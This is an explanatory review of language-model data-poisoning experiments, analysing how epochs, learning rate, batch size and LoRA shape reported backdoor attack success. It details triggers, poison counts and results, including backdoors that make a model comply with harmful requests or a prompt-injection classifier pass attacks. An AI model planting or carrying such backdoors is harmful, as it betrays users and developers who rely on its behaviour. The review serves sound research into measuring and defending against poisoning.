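# Epoch count, learning rate and overtraining in language model poisoning experiments

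## What is a poisoning experiment, and where do epochs and learning rate enter it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through the data it learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning attacks broadly as attacks during the training stage, and traces the first known one to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Some poisoning degrades a model on every input, and its owner can usually see the damage in ordinary performance figures. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger. NIST classes backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation, meaning that the model goes wrong on a small set of inputs and keeps working on the rest.

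Developers build a language model in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, mostly from the public web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (training on example prompts paired with the answers the model should give), preference training (on judgements of which answer is better) and reinforcement learning (on rewards for answers the model itself produces). An attacker could target any of these. Supervised fine-tuning is convenient to study because the datasets can be small and the runs cheap. Its data also often come from outside the company, such as from contractors, public repositories or users. It is less clear how easily a real attacker could tamper with those data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that researchers have studied the feasibility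 of doing so less than that of poisoning the public web.

### The parts of an experiment

An early experiment by Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, has all the usual parts of a poisoning experiment. They started with T5, an open language model from Google, and a clean training set of ten classification datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic comments, with about 500 examples each. They then added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples, which are examples an attacker has written or altered to change the trained model's behaviour, to five of the ten datasets. The trigger was the phrase "James Bond", and the planted behaviour was to treat any text containing it as positive. In the cruder version of the attack, the poisoned examples were negative texts about James Bond labelled "positive". In the stealthier version, every label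 was correct, and the attacker searched for positive texts that repeated the name often and that a model would tend to misread as negative.

They then trained the model on the mixture and tested it on thirteen datasets it had never seen, because a model that had only memorised the poisoned examples would show no effect on new texts. They inserted "James Bond" into negative texts from these datasets and counted how often the model called the result positive. Wan and colleagues also ran an unpoisoned model through the same test, since inserting the name might confuse any classifier. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the poisoned three-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the test texts. With 100 correctly labelled examples, the figure was 55.6%.

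The attack success rate is the share of held-out inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. It can mislead on its own. If the planted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, a model that fine-tuning has made compliant with or without the trigger would score close to 100% despite having no backdoor. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger, and it measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger.

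Their own fine-tuning experiment shows the three together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, on ordinary harmless instructions and on harmful requests followed by refusals. They added poisoned examples, which were harmful requests that ended in a trigger of three Latin words and got a compliant answer. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. It behaved normally on all inputs without the trigger and on 93% of inputs with a similar phrase. So the model had learned to respond to the trigger rather than to comply in general, though similar phrases sometimes worked too.

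Some attacks need no inserted phrase. In the benchmark *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the task itself acts as the trigger. When asked for a poem, a poisoned model includes "Guatemala" or the year 1997, and it leaves both out of its answers to other tasks. The attack success rate is then the share of poems that contain the planted term.

### The training run

Between the poisoned dataset and the test lies the training run, and this is where epochs and learning rate come in. The training program divides the dataset into batches. A batch, in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, is the set of examples used in one training iteration. For each batch the program computes a gradient, which gives for every weight in the model the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the error. It then changes the weights once, in the direction that lowers the error. That change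 is an update, or step. In the simplest method the rule is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate scales how far each update moves the weights. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient first, then multiply the result by the learning rate. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, so a ten-epoch run trains the model on every example ten times.

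A learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes during a run. Souly and colleagues mostly kept the rate constant at 5 × 10⁻⁵, but in a separate set of runs they decreased it linearly from that value. Many training recipes begin with a warm-up, a short period in which the rate rises from near zero. When the rate decreases over a run, a poisoned example with the same gradient changes the weights less if it appears later.

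Experimenters also choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to the frozen one. The rank is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. LoRA needs less memory and compute, so it is common in small experiments.

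### Counting poisoned examples

Three formulas cover most of the bookkeeping:

- updates = examples × epochs / batch size
- exposures = distinct poisoned examples × epochs
- poison rate = poisoned examples / all examples

An exposure is one visit to a poisoned example during training. The total number of updates is the run's update budget.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 105,000 examples for ten epochs and another on 1,050,000 examples for one epoch, both with batches of 128. The formula gives 8,203 updates for each run, close to the reported 8,210 and 8,204. The reported counts are slightly higher because each epoch ends with a partly filled batch that still requires a full update, and the first run had ten of these. The small set held 5,000 poisoned examples and the large one 50,000, so both runs had a poison rate of 4.8% and 50,000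 exposures to poisoned examples. The runs differed in whether those exposures came from 5,000 examples repeated ten times or 50,000 examples used once.

The poison rate does not depend on the number of epochs. Training for ten epochs instead of one multiplies exposures to both poisoned and clean examples by ten, so their ratio stays the same. A paper can therefore report "2% poisoned" both for a run in which the model saw poisoned examples 100 times and for one in which it saw them 1,000 times.

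The table compares the setting of Wan and colleagues, with 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 for ten epochs, to one with the same 100 among one million examples for a single epoch, which is closer to a large training run. The middle column changes only the number of epochs, and all columns assume a batch size of 32.

| | 100 among 5,000, ten epochs | 100 among 5,000, one epoch | 100 among 1,000,000, one epoch |
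|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Exposures | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Updates | about 1,560 | about 156 | 31,250 |
| Poisoned examples per batch, on average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.0032 |

In the small run, a poisoned example comes up roughly every second update. In the large run, one comes up about every 312 updates, and each is seen only once. The attacker has done the same work in both cases, but the small run has ten times as many exposures, 200 times the poison rate and one-twentieth as many updates. If the attack worked in the small run and failed in the large one, nobody could tell from those two results which difference was responsible.

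The attacker also controls only one of these quantities. In the threat model of Sun and colleagues, the attacker can insert examples but cannot alter the training algorithm or the order of the data. Whoever trains the model chooses the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate. In a laboratory experiment, the same researcher acts as both attacker and trainer, and can choose training settings that favor the attack.

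### Overtraining, in two senses

"Overtraining" already refers to long pretraining, as in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), so using it for all repeated training on a small dataset can be confusing. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to pretrain on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and developers often go far beyond it. The paper finds that this extra pretraining can make a model less adaptable, most severely when the fine-tuning task is a poor match for what the model learned in pretraining.

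In fine-tuning, overtraining means training past the point where held-out performance on the intended task stops improving, and this is the sense relevant to poisoning experiments with small datasets. Showing that a run was overtrained requires the curve of held-out performance over training, because a high epoch count alone is not enough. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, validation accuracy after two epochs was still 4.5% below its level after ten, so at least some of the later training improved performance on the intended task.

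### What a confound is, and two claims about the recipe

A confound is something that changes along with the factor under study and could itself produce the result. Sun and colleagues provide a ready example. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean and 10 poisoned examples for six epochs, a length they chose so that the poison could "fully manifest". On three models, LoRA gave a mean attack success rate of 43.1%, and full fine-tuning gave 4.7%. They attribute the gap to dilution: LoRA confines the updates to a small subspace, where a faint signal keeps more of its influence. That may be right. But their LoRA runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and their full fine-tuning runs 10⁻⁵, so the method and the step size changed together, and either could account for the gap. (Equal learning rates would not settle it either, because a step of a given size in the adapter does not move the model as far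 as the same step in the full weights.)

Clarke and colleagues had a similar problem and checked for it. Their poison was 5,000 lists of numbers that a model, instructed to answer in German, wrote in reply to prompts mentioning the name Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael. The clean data seemed to strengthen the poison, but because the number of epochs was fixed at ten, it had also raised the number of updates from about 400 to 8,210. They therefore trained on the poison alone for 8,210 updates, which took more than 200 epochs. The rate of German answers stayed at zero, so extra training could not explain the effect.

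Experiments on defences involve two training runs, one that plants the backdoor and one meant to remove it. Each has its own epoch count and learning rate, and either set of choices can skew the result. If the backdoor survives, it may be hard to remove, or the removal run may have been weak compared with the run that planted it.

The suspicion that training recipes account for published attack success can mean two things. The existence claim is that the attack works only because of the recipe, and that under a realistic recipe the backdoor would not form, however many poisoned examples an attacker could plausibly place. The threshold claim is that the recipe changes the poison threshold, which is the number of distinct poisoned examples needed to reach a stated attack success rate, say 80%, under a given recipe. On a graph of attack success against the number of poisoned examples, a gentler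 recipe would shift the curve to the right if the threshold claim is correct, and make it a flat line if the existence claim is correct.

The fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues on Llama visited each example once and still planted the backdoor, so repetition was not necessary, and in that respect the existence claim fails for that attack at that learning rate. The threshold claim is more plausible, and its importance depends on how far the threshold moves. Wan and colleagues assume an attacker who can place 50 to 500 examples. If a realistic recipe raised the threshold from 100 to 300, it would hardly affect that attacker. If it raised the threshold to 10,000, the attacker could not place enough examples, and the two claims would differ little in practice. A single failed attack cannot show which claim is right. A success rate of zero after one pass at a low learning rate with 100 poisoned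 examples is consistent with a rate that stays at zero however many examples are added, and also with one that starts to rise at 200.

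## Why would repeated passes and large steps teach a model a rare trigger?

How far a training recipe moves the poison threshold depends on how much the model learns from each pass over a poisoned example. A short calculation that simplifies training to plain gradient descent gives a first estimate and shows how the quantities an experimenter chooses combine.

Write L_p for the model's average loss on poisoned examples, a number that falls as the planted answers become more probable. Let g_p be the gradient of that loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean examples. If a batch holds B examples, m of them poisoned, its average gradient is

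g = (m/B)·g_p + ((B − m)/B)·g_c

and an update with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg. For a small move, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with the move. (The dot product of two gradients is positive when they point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they conflict.) Substituting g gives

change in L_p ≈ −η [ (m/B)·|g_p|² + ((B − m)/B)·(g_p·g_c) ]

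*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the same approximation in TracIn, a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction by adding up such changes over a training run.

The first term in the brackets always lowers the poison loss. Over a whole run, m/B adds up to exposures divided by batch size, so if the gradients stayed constant, the poison's total push would be η × exposures × |g_p|² / B. In the earlier example of 100 poisoned examples among 5,000, with batches of 32, ten epochs give a push of about 31·η|g_p|², and one epoch gives 3.1·η|g_p|². Multiplying the learning rate by ten in the one-epoch run would make up the difference, so exposures and learning rate can partly substitute for each other. The poison rate does not appear in this term, so the same 100 examples among a million, visited once, also give 3.1·η|g_p|².

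Clean data matter only through g_p·g_c. Among 5,000 examples there are 49 clean ones for every poisoned one, so a g_p·g_c of −|g_p|²/49 would cancel the poison's effect. Among a million, with the same number poisoned, −|g_p|²/9,999 would be enough. If clean gradients steadily opposed the poison even slightly, dilution would defeat most attacks. But Souly and colleagues found that going from 1,000 to 100,000 fine-tuning examples barely changed the success of a given number of poisoned ones, probably because their Llama model could already follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When a model already fits the clean data, the average clean gradient is close to zero, so it can't oppose the poison much, whatever its direction.

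### Where the approximation breaks down

The calculation ignores terms that grow with the square of the step size. Because the loss surface is curved, the gradient changes noticeably over the course of a step at a high learning rate, and doubling the rate no longer doubles the effect. The poison gradient also shrinks as the model learns the planted behaviour, so a tenth pass usually adds less than an early one.

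The optimiser is a larger problem. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes TracIn's idealised setting, plain gradient descent on one example at a time, as unrealistic in practice. Most language model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Multiplying every gradient by ten would leave the step almost unchanged, so |g_p|² no longer sets the size of the push as it does in the formula. The choice of optimiser can determine whether an attack works at all. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues with German-tainted number lists, adapters on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned the planted behaviour when trained with AdamW but never with plain gradient descent.

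The same experiment exposes another gap, because there clean number lists strengthened the poison. The formula values a clean gradient only by its immediate effect on the poison loss, and it has no room for clean data that change what later updates teach. Clarke and colleagues offer a small regression model as a possible explanation. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael), so the model could attribute the German to either. A penalty on large weights favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an association with number lists has no effect in ordinary chat. Clean lists without the name rule out that attribution. In the regression, the fraction of the trait that appears on a chat prompt with the trigger is

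L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists using the task and the trigger, with a much smaller than c. For 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples. With unrelated clean data (q = 0) it stays at 3%. So the rule that clean data matter only as far as they oppose the poison holds for a single update, and can fail over a run.

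### Does a model learn the task or the trigger first?

The formula also doesn't specify the order in which a model learns the task and the trigger. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues proposed that the model learns the task first. In their account, it learns the features that most of the data share during a moderate-fitting stage, then also learns the trigger during an overfitting stage. If so, stopping training before the overfitting stage would produce a working classifier without the backdoor, even from a poisoned dataset.

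They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews by sentiment, news items by topic, and posts as hateful or not. As triggers, they inserted meaningless words such as "cf" and "mn" or rewrote the whole text in a fixed grammatical form. On the film reviews, they also tried inserting a sentence and rewriting the text in the style of the Bible. To keep the model in the moderate-fitting stage, they cut the number of epochs, lowered the learning rate or reduced the model's capacity to change. They reduced this capacity by generating all the trainable weights from a bottleneck of 1 to 256 numbers.

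Reducing capacity worked best against word triggers. On film reviews, narrowing one adapter's bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut attack success from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. That success rate is close to the rate at which such a classifier would misclassify reviews anyway. For the inserted sentence, Zhu and colleagues report these results from ordinary fine-tuning. The third column is the product of the first two.

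| Epochs | Learning rate | Rate × epochs | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 35.2% | 90.8% |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.8% | 91.6% |

Treating epochs and learning rate as substitutes looks like a fair first guess, and it agrees with the finding by Souly and colleagues that lower learning rates require more poisoned examples. If the two were perfect substitutes, runs with the same product of epochs and learning rate would give the same result. Clean accuracy is nearly the same in such runs, but attack success is higher when training takes many small steps, by 7 points in one pair and 26 in the other. There are no error bars, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

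The name "overfitting stage" is a little misleading here. After two epochs, attack success had already reached 87%, while clean accuracy still had almost two points to gain. The model learned most of the backdoor while it was still improving at its intended task, so the run was not overtrained in the sense used for these experiments. Training for only one epoch weakened the attack, but the backdoor still worked about a third of the time, and the model was four points less accurate than in the ten-epoch run.

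Models also learn rare patterns other than triggers late. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items, making news classification the rare task. Training for one epoch instead of ten lowered accuracy by 9 points on news and about 1 on film reviews. With the learning rate cut from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, accuracy fell by 24 points on news and 2 on film reviews. Using fewer epochs or a lower learning rate therefore suppresses rare patterns in general, including harmless ones a developer may want the model to learn.

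### The opposite finding

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained BERT-base, a close relative of RoBERTa, on the same film reviews with four nonsense words as triggers. They then split the model's function from input to output into a low-frequency part, which changes slowly as the input changes, and a high-frequency part, which changes quickly. Neural networks tend to fit the low-frequency part of a function first.

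A backdoor is almost entirely low-frequency, because every input with the trigger gets the same label whatever else it contains. The backdoor mapping's high-frequency share was typically about a hundredth of the clean mapping's. As the theory predicts, the backdoor converged faster. Its error dropped quickly to a small value, while the error on clean inputs declined gradually. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) had found the same pattern in experiments on images. For all nine attacks tested, the training loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs.

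The two papers on text both used film-review classification and the trigger words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq", so neither the simplicity of the trigger nor the difference between classification and generation can explain why their results disagree. The disagreement may come mostly from what each paper measured. Zhu and colleagues tracked accuracy and attack success, which depend only on which label gets the highest score. A pretrained model can get most reviews right within a fraction of an epoch, long before its outputs settle close to the correct labels. Wu and colleagues tracked the distance between the outputs and those labels, and they also report that the backdoor's error "fluctuates initially" before it drops. A backdoor that the model starts learning late but finishes learning quickly would fit both sets of results.

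The difficulty of the clean task explains more of the conflict with the image experiments. Zhu and colleagues point out that the image models in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* started without pretraining, so they had to learn visual features and classification at once, while the trigger was easy to learn from the start. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model at a low learning rate, it learned the clean task before it learned the small patch that served as a trigger. Neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate prevented the backdoor when the trigger was blended into the whole image.

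The kind of trigger also matters, and short triggers are not necessarily easier to learn. At a 10% poison rate and the narrowest bottleneck, Zhu and colleagues measured 11.6% attack success for inserted words and 42.1% for grammatical rewriting, which alters the entire sentence. On news topics, grammatical triggers largely survived cuts in epochs and learning rate. The model has the information it needs for simpler triggers early on. *Setting the Trap* (2023) trained small classifiers on the frozen layers of RoBERTa-base, and those on the lowest four layers fitted the poisoned examples within about 500 steps. But a fine-tuned model might not use the information available in those layers first.

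A model learns a backdoor faster when a larger share of its training data is poisoned. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, found that the loss on poisoned images usually fell faster than on clean ones, and more so with more poison and stronger triggers. Its explanation, which fits the one-step formula, is that poisoned examples all lead to the same label, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up, while clean examples lead to many labels and their gradients partly cancel. In some cases with BadNets, an attack that stamps a small patch on the image, the model learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, but the attack still reached a high success rate by the end of training.

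None of these comparisons switches between classification and generation while keeping the trigger and poison share fixed. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on generation, the models could already do the clean task before the poison was introduced, so there may be no separate early stage in which to stop training. When they resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on batches made up entirely of poison, the attack was strong after four updates. The moderate-fitting account therefore describes a pretrained model learning a new classification task, and it gives little reason to expect that one epoch at a low learning rate would protect an assistant that already works.

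### Packing poison into batches

Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned texts in a batch. They resumed Pythia's pretraining from the halfway point, with batches of 1,024 texts. Each poisoned text switched from English to German after the Latin trigger used in their fine-tuning runs. Poisoned texts made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

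At a given density, the spacing of the poisoned batches made no difference to the number of poisoned texts the attack needed, but denser batches increased that number. Under the one-step formula, a batch with 512 poisoned texts should have the same effect as five batches with about 102 each. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poison, and that packing the texts together provides fewer of them. Both of the formula's omissions would make dense batches less effective per text. Over five updates, training recomputes the gradient four times, while one large update follows a single direction. Adam's normalisation also means that a batch with five times as much poison does not move the weights five times as far. The number of steps cannot be the only factor, though, because the attack needed slightly fewer of them with denser batches.

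They expect this effect to matter little in real attacks, where poison is sparse. It also matters little in most small laboratory runs. In the earlier example with batches of 32, a batch contained 0.64 poisoned examples on average, so a poisoned example was usually the only one in its batch. Ten epochs therefore provide about ten times as many updates on poison as one epoch.

Sparse poison may also fail because of noise in small batches. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean number lists for ten epochs, three times at each of five batch sizes. German answers never appeared with batches of 16, 32 or 64, which had the fewest poisoned examples per batch. With batches of 256, which averaged 1.27 poisoned examples, the highest rates of German answers in the three runs were 24%, 2% and 24%. Both the formula and the idea of sequential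 steps predict the reverse, because smaller batches mean more updates and, by the formula, a larger push from each poisoned example. But these poisoned lists contained no German and their signal was very faint, so at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ the noise in small batches may have drowned it out. With 1,500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, the effect still appeared at an average of only 0.48 poisoned examples per batch.

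### Memorised rows or a learned rule

A model can lower its loss on poisoned examples by memorising the planted answers to those particular prompts, or by learning to produce the behaviour whenever the trigger appears, which is the only one of the two that counts as a backdoor. Repeated passes over a small dataset are well known to encourage memorisation, so high attack success after ten epochs may reflect only memorisation.

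The one-step formula also applies to a triggered prompt that was not in the training data if |g_p|² is replaced with g_test·g_p, where g_test is the gradient on the new prompt. This product is near zero if training changes only what is specific to each row, so the new prompt is unaffected. If the poisoned rows share a component that links the trigger to the behaviour, the new prompt's loss falls too. Attack success on held-out prompts measures this transfer, so a high rate is evidence that the model learned a rule and cannot come from memorised rows alone. The test requires held-out prompts that differ from the training prompts, which is why Souly and colleagues removed training questions that resembled the test questions.

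An attack's success on held-out examples doesn't show which rule the model learned. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system. The trigger phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", refers to an internet standards document and made the classifier pass an injection as harmless. The training setup was typical of small experiments, with 546 clean examples, a rank-16 adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 200 updates of 16 examples each, or between five and six epochs. With ten poisoned examples, the attack worked on 1.7% of held-out injections, and with 25 it worked on all of them. Averages over three runs were 31% with 15 poisoned examples and 73% with 20.

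Lelle then changed the trigger, testing one model at each poison count:

| Prefix on held-out injections | 15 poisoned | 20 poisoned | 25 poisoned | 50 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC number and section | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| Other standards, such as ISO, with a section | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |

With 20 poisoned examples, the model responded twice as often to the exact phrase as to other RFC references. With 25, it responded to both almost equally often. Lelle suggests that the model first comes close to memorising the phrase and later learns the simpler feature "RFC". The evidence for this progression is weak, because each count was tested on only one model and the ratio between the table's first two rows falls from 64% to 49% before it rises. Memorising a trigger phrase is different from memorising training examples, since even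 the weakest of these backdoors worked on some unseen prompts. The model can also learn a different rule from the one the attacker intended, which near-trigger accuracy is designed to detect. A Llama model with one billion parameters, trained on the same poison, responded to almost any prefix that began with "per".

Repetition can substitute for variety in some settings but not others. In Clarke and colleagues' matched runs with clean data, German answers reached 72% and 77% in two sets with 5,000 poisoned lists seen ten times, and 84% with 50,000 lists seen once, so repeating one example ten times worked nearly as well as showing ten different ones. Without clean data, repetition was not a substitute. Gemma never answered new prompts in German after training on 15,000 poisoned lists for 50 epochs (750,000 exposures), but it did so in up to 26% of answers on average after training on 50,000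 lists for ten epochs (500,000 exposures).

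## How much does attack success depend on the number of epochs?

In the James Bond experiment, attack success rose sharply with the number of epochs. Wan and colleagues trained T5 models with Tk-Instruct, an existing setup for teaching T5 to follow instructions, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and with 100 mislabelled examples in the data. The three-billion-parameter model misclassified 21.4% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. Most of the change came between the third and sixth epochs, or between 300 and 600 exposures to poisoned examples. A model with 11 billion parameters also changed most over those epochs, and larger models generally needed fewer epochs to reach a given success rate. Stopping early also weakened the stealthier attack, in which every label was correct.

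The losses on the poisoned examples fit this timing. After two epochs they were still unusually high, so Wan and colleagues could use them to filter out poison, but after six epochs they no longer stood out.

Validation accuracy rose much faster than attack success, which is consistent with a model learning a rare trigger late. Stopping after two epochs therefore prevented most of the attack's success, with a modest loss of validation accuracy. Wan and colleagues also trained for the full ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the original. The second column of the table shows the learning rate summed over each run, as a fraction of the full run's total.

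| Run | Summed learning rate | Attack success | Change in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 92.8% | – |
| 2 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 1/5 | 21.4% | −4.5 points |
| 10 epochs at 10⁻⁶ | 1/10 | 29.9% | −8.0 points |

The last run's attack was stronger than the two-epoch run's, but it would have been the weakest of all if the sum determined how much of the backdoor the model learned. The last run's accuracy did fall, as expected from the sum. (The figure of one fifth assumes a constant rate. If the rate fell linearly to zero over ten epochs, the first two would account for 36% of the total, and the mismatch would be larger.) Many small steps also tended to favour the attack in Zhu and colleagues' runs. Lower accuracy could also explain the stronger attack, because the test counts every negative text that the model calls positive, including those it would have got wrong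 without any poison. A model that is 8 points less accurate probably makes more such mistakes.

The difference between 21.4% and 29.9% may also be noise, because each figure seems to come from a single run. Results varied enough between runs that Wan and colleagues repeated their experiments on the number of poisoned examples three times and averaged the results. In a second attack, meant to make the model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, they spread the poison over 18 tasks. Accuracy then fell by 8.0 points in some runs and by as many as 43.5 in others. The drop from 92.8% to below 30% is much less likely to be noise, because two different ways of training less both produced it.

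### Newer measurements

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of epochs with far fewer poisoned examples. The experiments used three kinds of trigger and fine-tuned three small models that write summaries of code (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) on 10,000 Java functions, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of one. With 5 or 10 poisoned functions, attack success was lower in epochs one to three than in epochs four to ten, and the difference was statistically significant across models and triggers. With 5 poisoned functions, average attack success on CodeT5 and PLBART was below 0.01% for the first three epochs and then rose considerably. With 500, attack success passed 99% in the first epoch.

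More epochs did not always raise attack success. For CodeT5+ with 5 poisoned functions and a fixed trigger, it fell steadily from over 90% at epoch four to about 25% at epoch ten. For CodeT5 with a different trigger, it declined from epoch seven on. Wang and colleagues think the models eventually memorised the few poisoned functions whole and stopped recognising the trigger in unfamiliar code. Testing the models on the poisoned functions themselves could check this, since a model that had memorised them should still give the planted summary. By the usual measure of summary quality, the models gained little from training past ten epochs but were not clearly getting worse before then, so the backdoor could start to fade before the model was overtrained on its intended task. This case is evidence against the suspicion that long training inflates attack success, because an experimenter who stopped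 at ten epochs would have reported a weaker attack than one who stopped at four.

The same study shows why an epoch is a poor unit for comparing experiments. With 10 poisoned functions, average attack success was above 80% at a batch size of 1 and below 5% at a batch size of 32. Over ten epochs, both settings give 100 exposures to poison, but the larger batch size cuts the number of updates from 100,000 to about 3,100. The one-step formula divides exposures by batch size, so at a fixed learning rate it predicts a push 32 times weaker. The larger batches also hurt ordinary learning, with PLBART scoring 2.7 on summary quality at a batch size of 32, against 18.3 for a clean model trained at the default batch size of 1. Because the model trained at a batch size of 32 had barely learned to summarise code, the attack's failure on it is weak evidence of what would happen to a developer who uses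 large batches and adjusts the other training settings to suit them.

A small number of exposures was enough for an attack to succeed on a larger model. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10 of the 1,000 problems in s1K, a public dataset with worked reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on it. Attack success rose sharply and levelled off around the third or fourth epoch, after 30 to 40 exposures. Their main experiments used three epochs, close to where success levelled off. The better version of their attack succeeded on an average of 79.0% of test questions over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

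The model's scores on mathematics and science tests rose over the same epochs as attack success. Wan and colleagues had found a period of training when the model was already good at its task and the backdoor was still weak, but this experiment had no such period. Stopping early would have left the model without much of the reasoning ability that the dataset was supposed to teach. The difference may be because Wan's model only had to learn to pick the right label, which a pretrained model does quickly, while long worked solutions take several passes to learn.

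In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attack success barely depended on the number of epochs. They trained adapters on Llama 2 7B with about 36,400 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The 364 poisoned instructions made up 1% of the data. Attack success was 93.2% after two epochs, 97.2% after four and 97.0% after six. They tested 500 prompts each time, so the last two figures differ by one prompt.

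### Saturation

The number of epochs could still matter despite the flat curve in that experiment. Liu and colleagues took their first measurement at the end of the second epoch, when the model had already had 728 exposures to poison. At the same point, Wan's model had had 200, and Wang's models had had 10 in the runs with 5 poisoned functions. Any rise in attack success in Liu's experiment happened before the first measurement, and a test partway through the first epoch might have caught it.

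Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attack is stable across the training lengths a user might choose. That conclusion is fair for 364 poisoned instructions and two to six epochs. The result does not show how many epochs the attack would need with 36 poisoned instructions, which is what an attacker who could place only a few would care about most.

Saturation can also hide the effect of other quantities. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained for five epochs and varied the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400. The planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Quadrupling the number of poisoned examples raised attack success by only 5 to 9 percentage points across three attacks, because success was already above 80% with 100 examples, which amounted to 500 exposures over five epochs. The curve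 would probably have been much steeper if the experiment had started from 5 or 10 poisoned examples.

Attack success can also stay flat across epochs because the model complied with most harmful requests from the start. Before any poisoning, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with about 83% of the benchmark's harmful requests when they contained a trigger. After poisoning, the average across five attacks was 89%, so a plot of attack success against epochs for this model would have room to rise by only a few points.

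An epoch experiment is most informative when the poison count is low enough that attack success can still grow after the first epoch. Wang and colleagues used only 5 or 10 poisoned functions in theirs because attacks at high poison rates already succeeded in the first epoch. Even with a suitable poison count, the number of exposures at which success rises varies between experiments. It was about 20 for some of Wang's models and 300 to 600 for Wan's. The two experiments differ in model, learning rate, task and planted behaviour, and any of these could explain the gap.

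### Checkpoints are not short runs

An experimenter can measure attack success after two epochs by saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, two epochs into a longer run, or by training a separate model for two epochs. Using checkpoints takes less compute, because one long run gives the whole curve of attack success against epochs. But a developer would want to know what happens if they train for two epochs instead of ten, and a checkpoint shows this only if the learning rate is constant.

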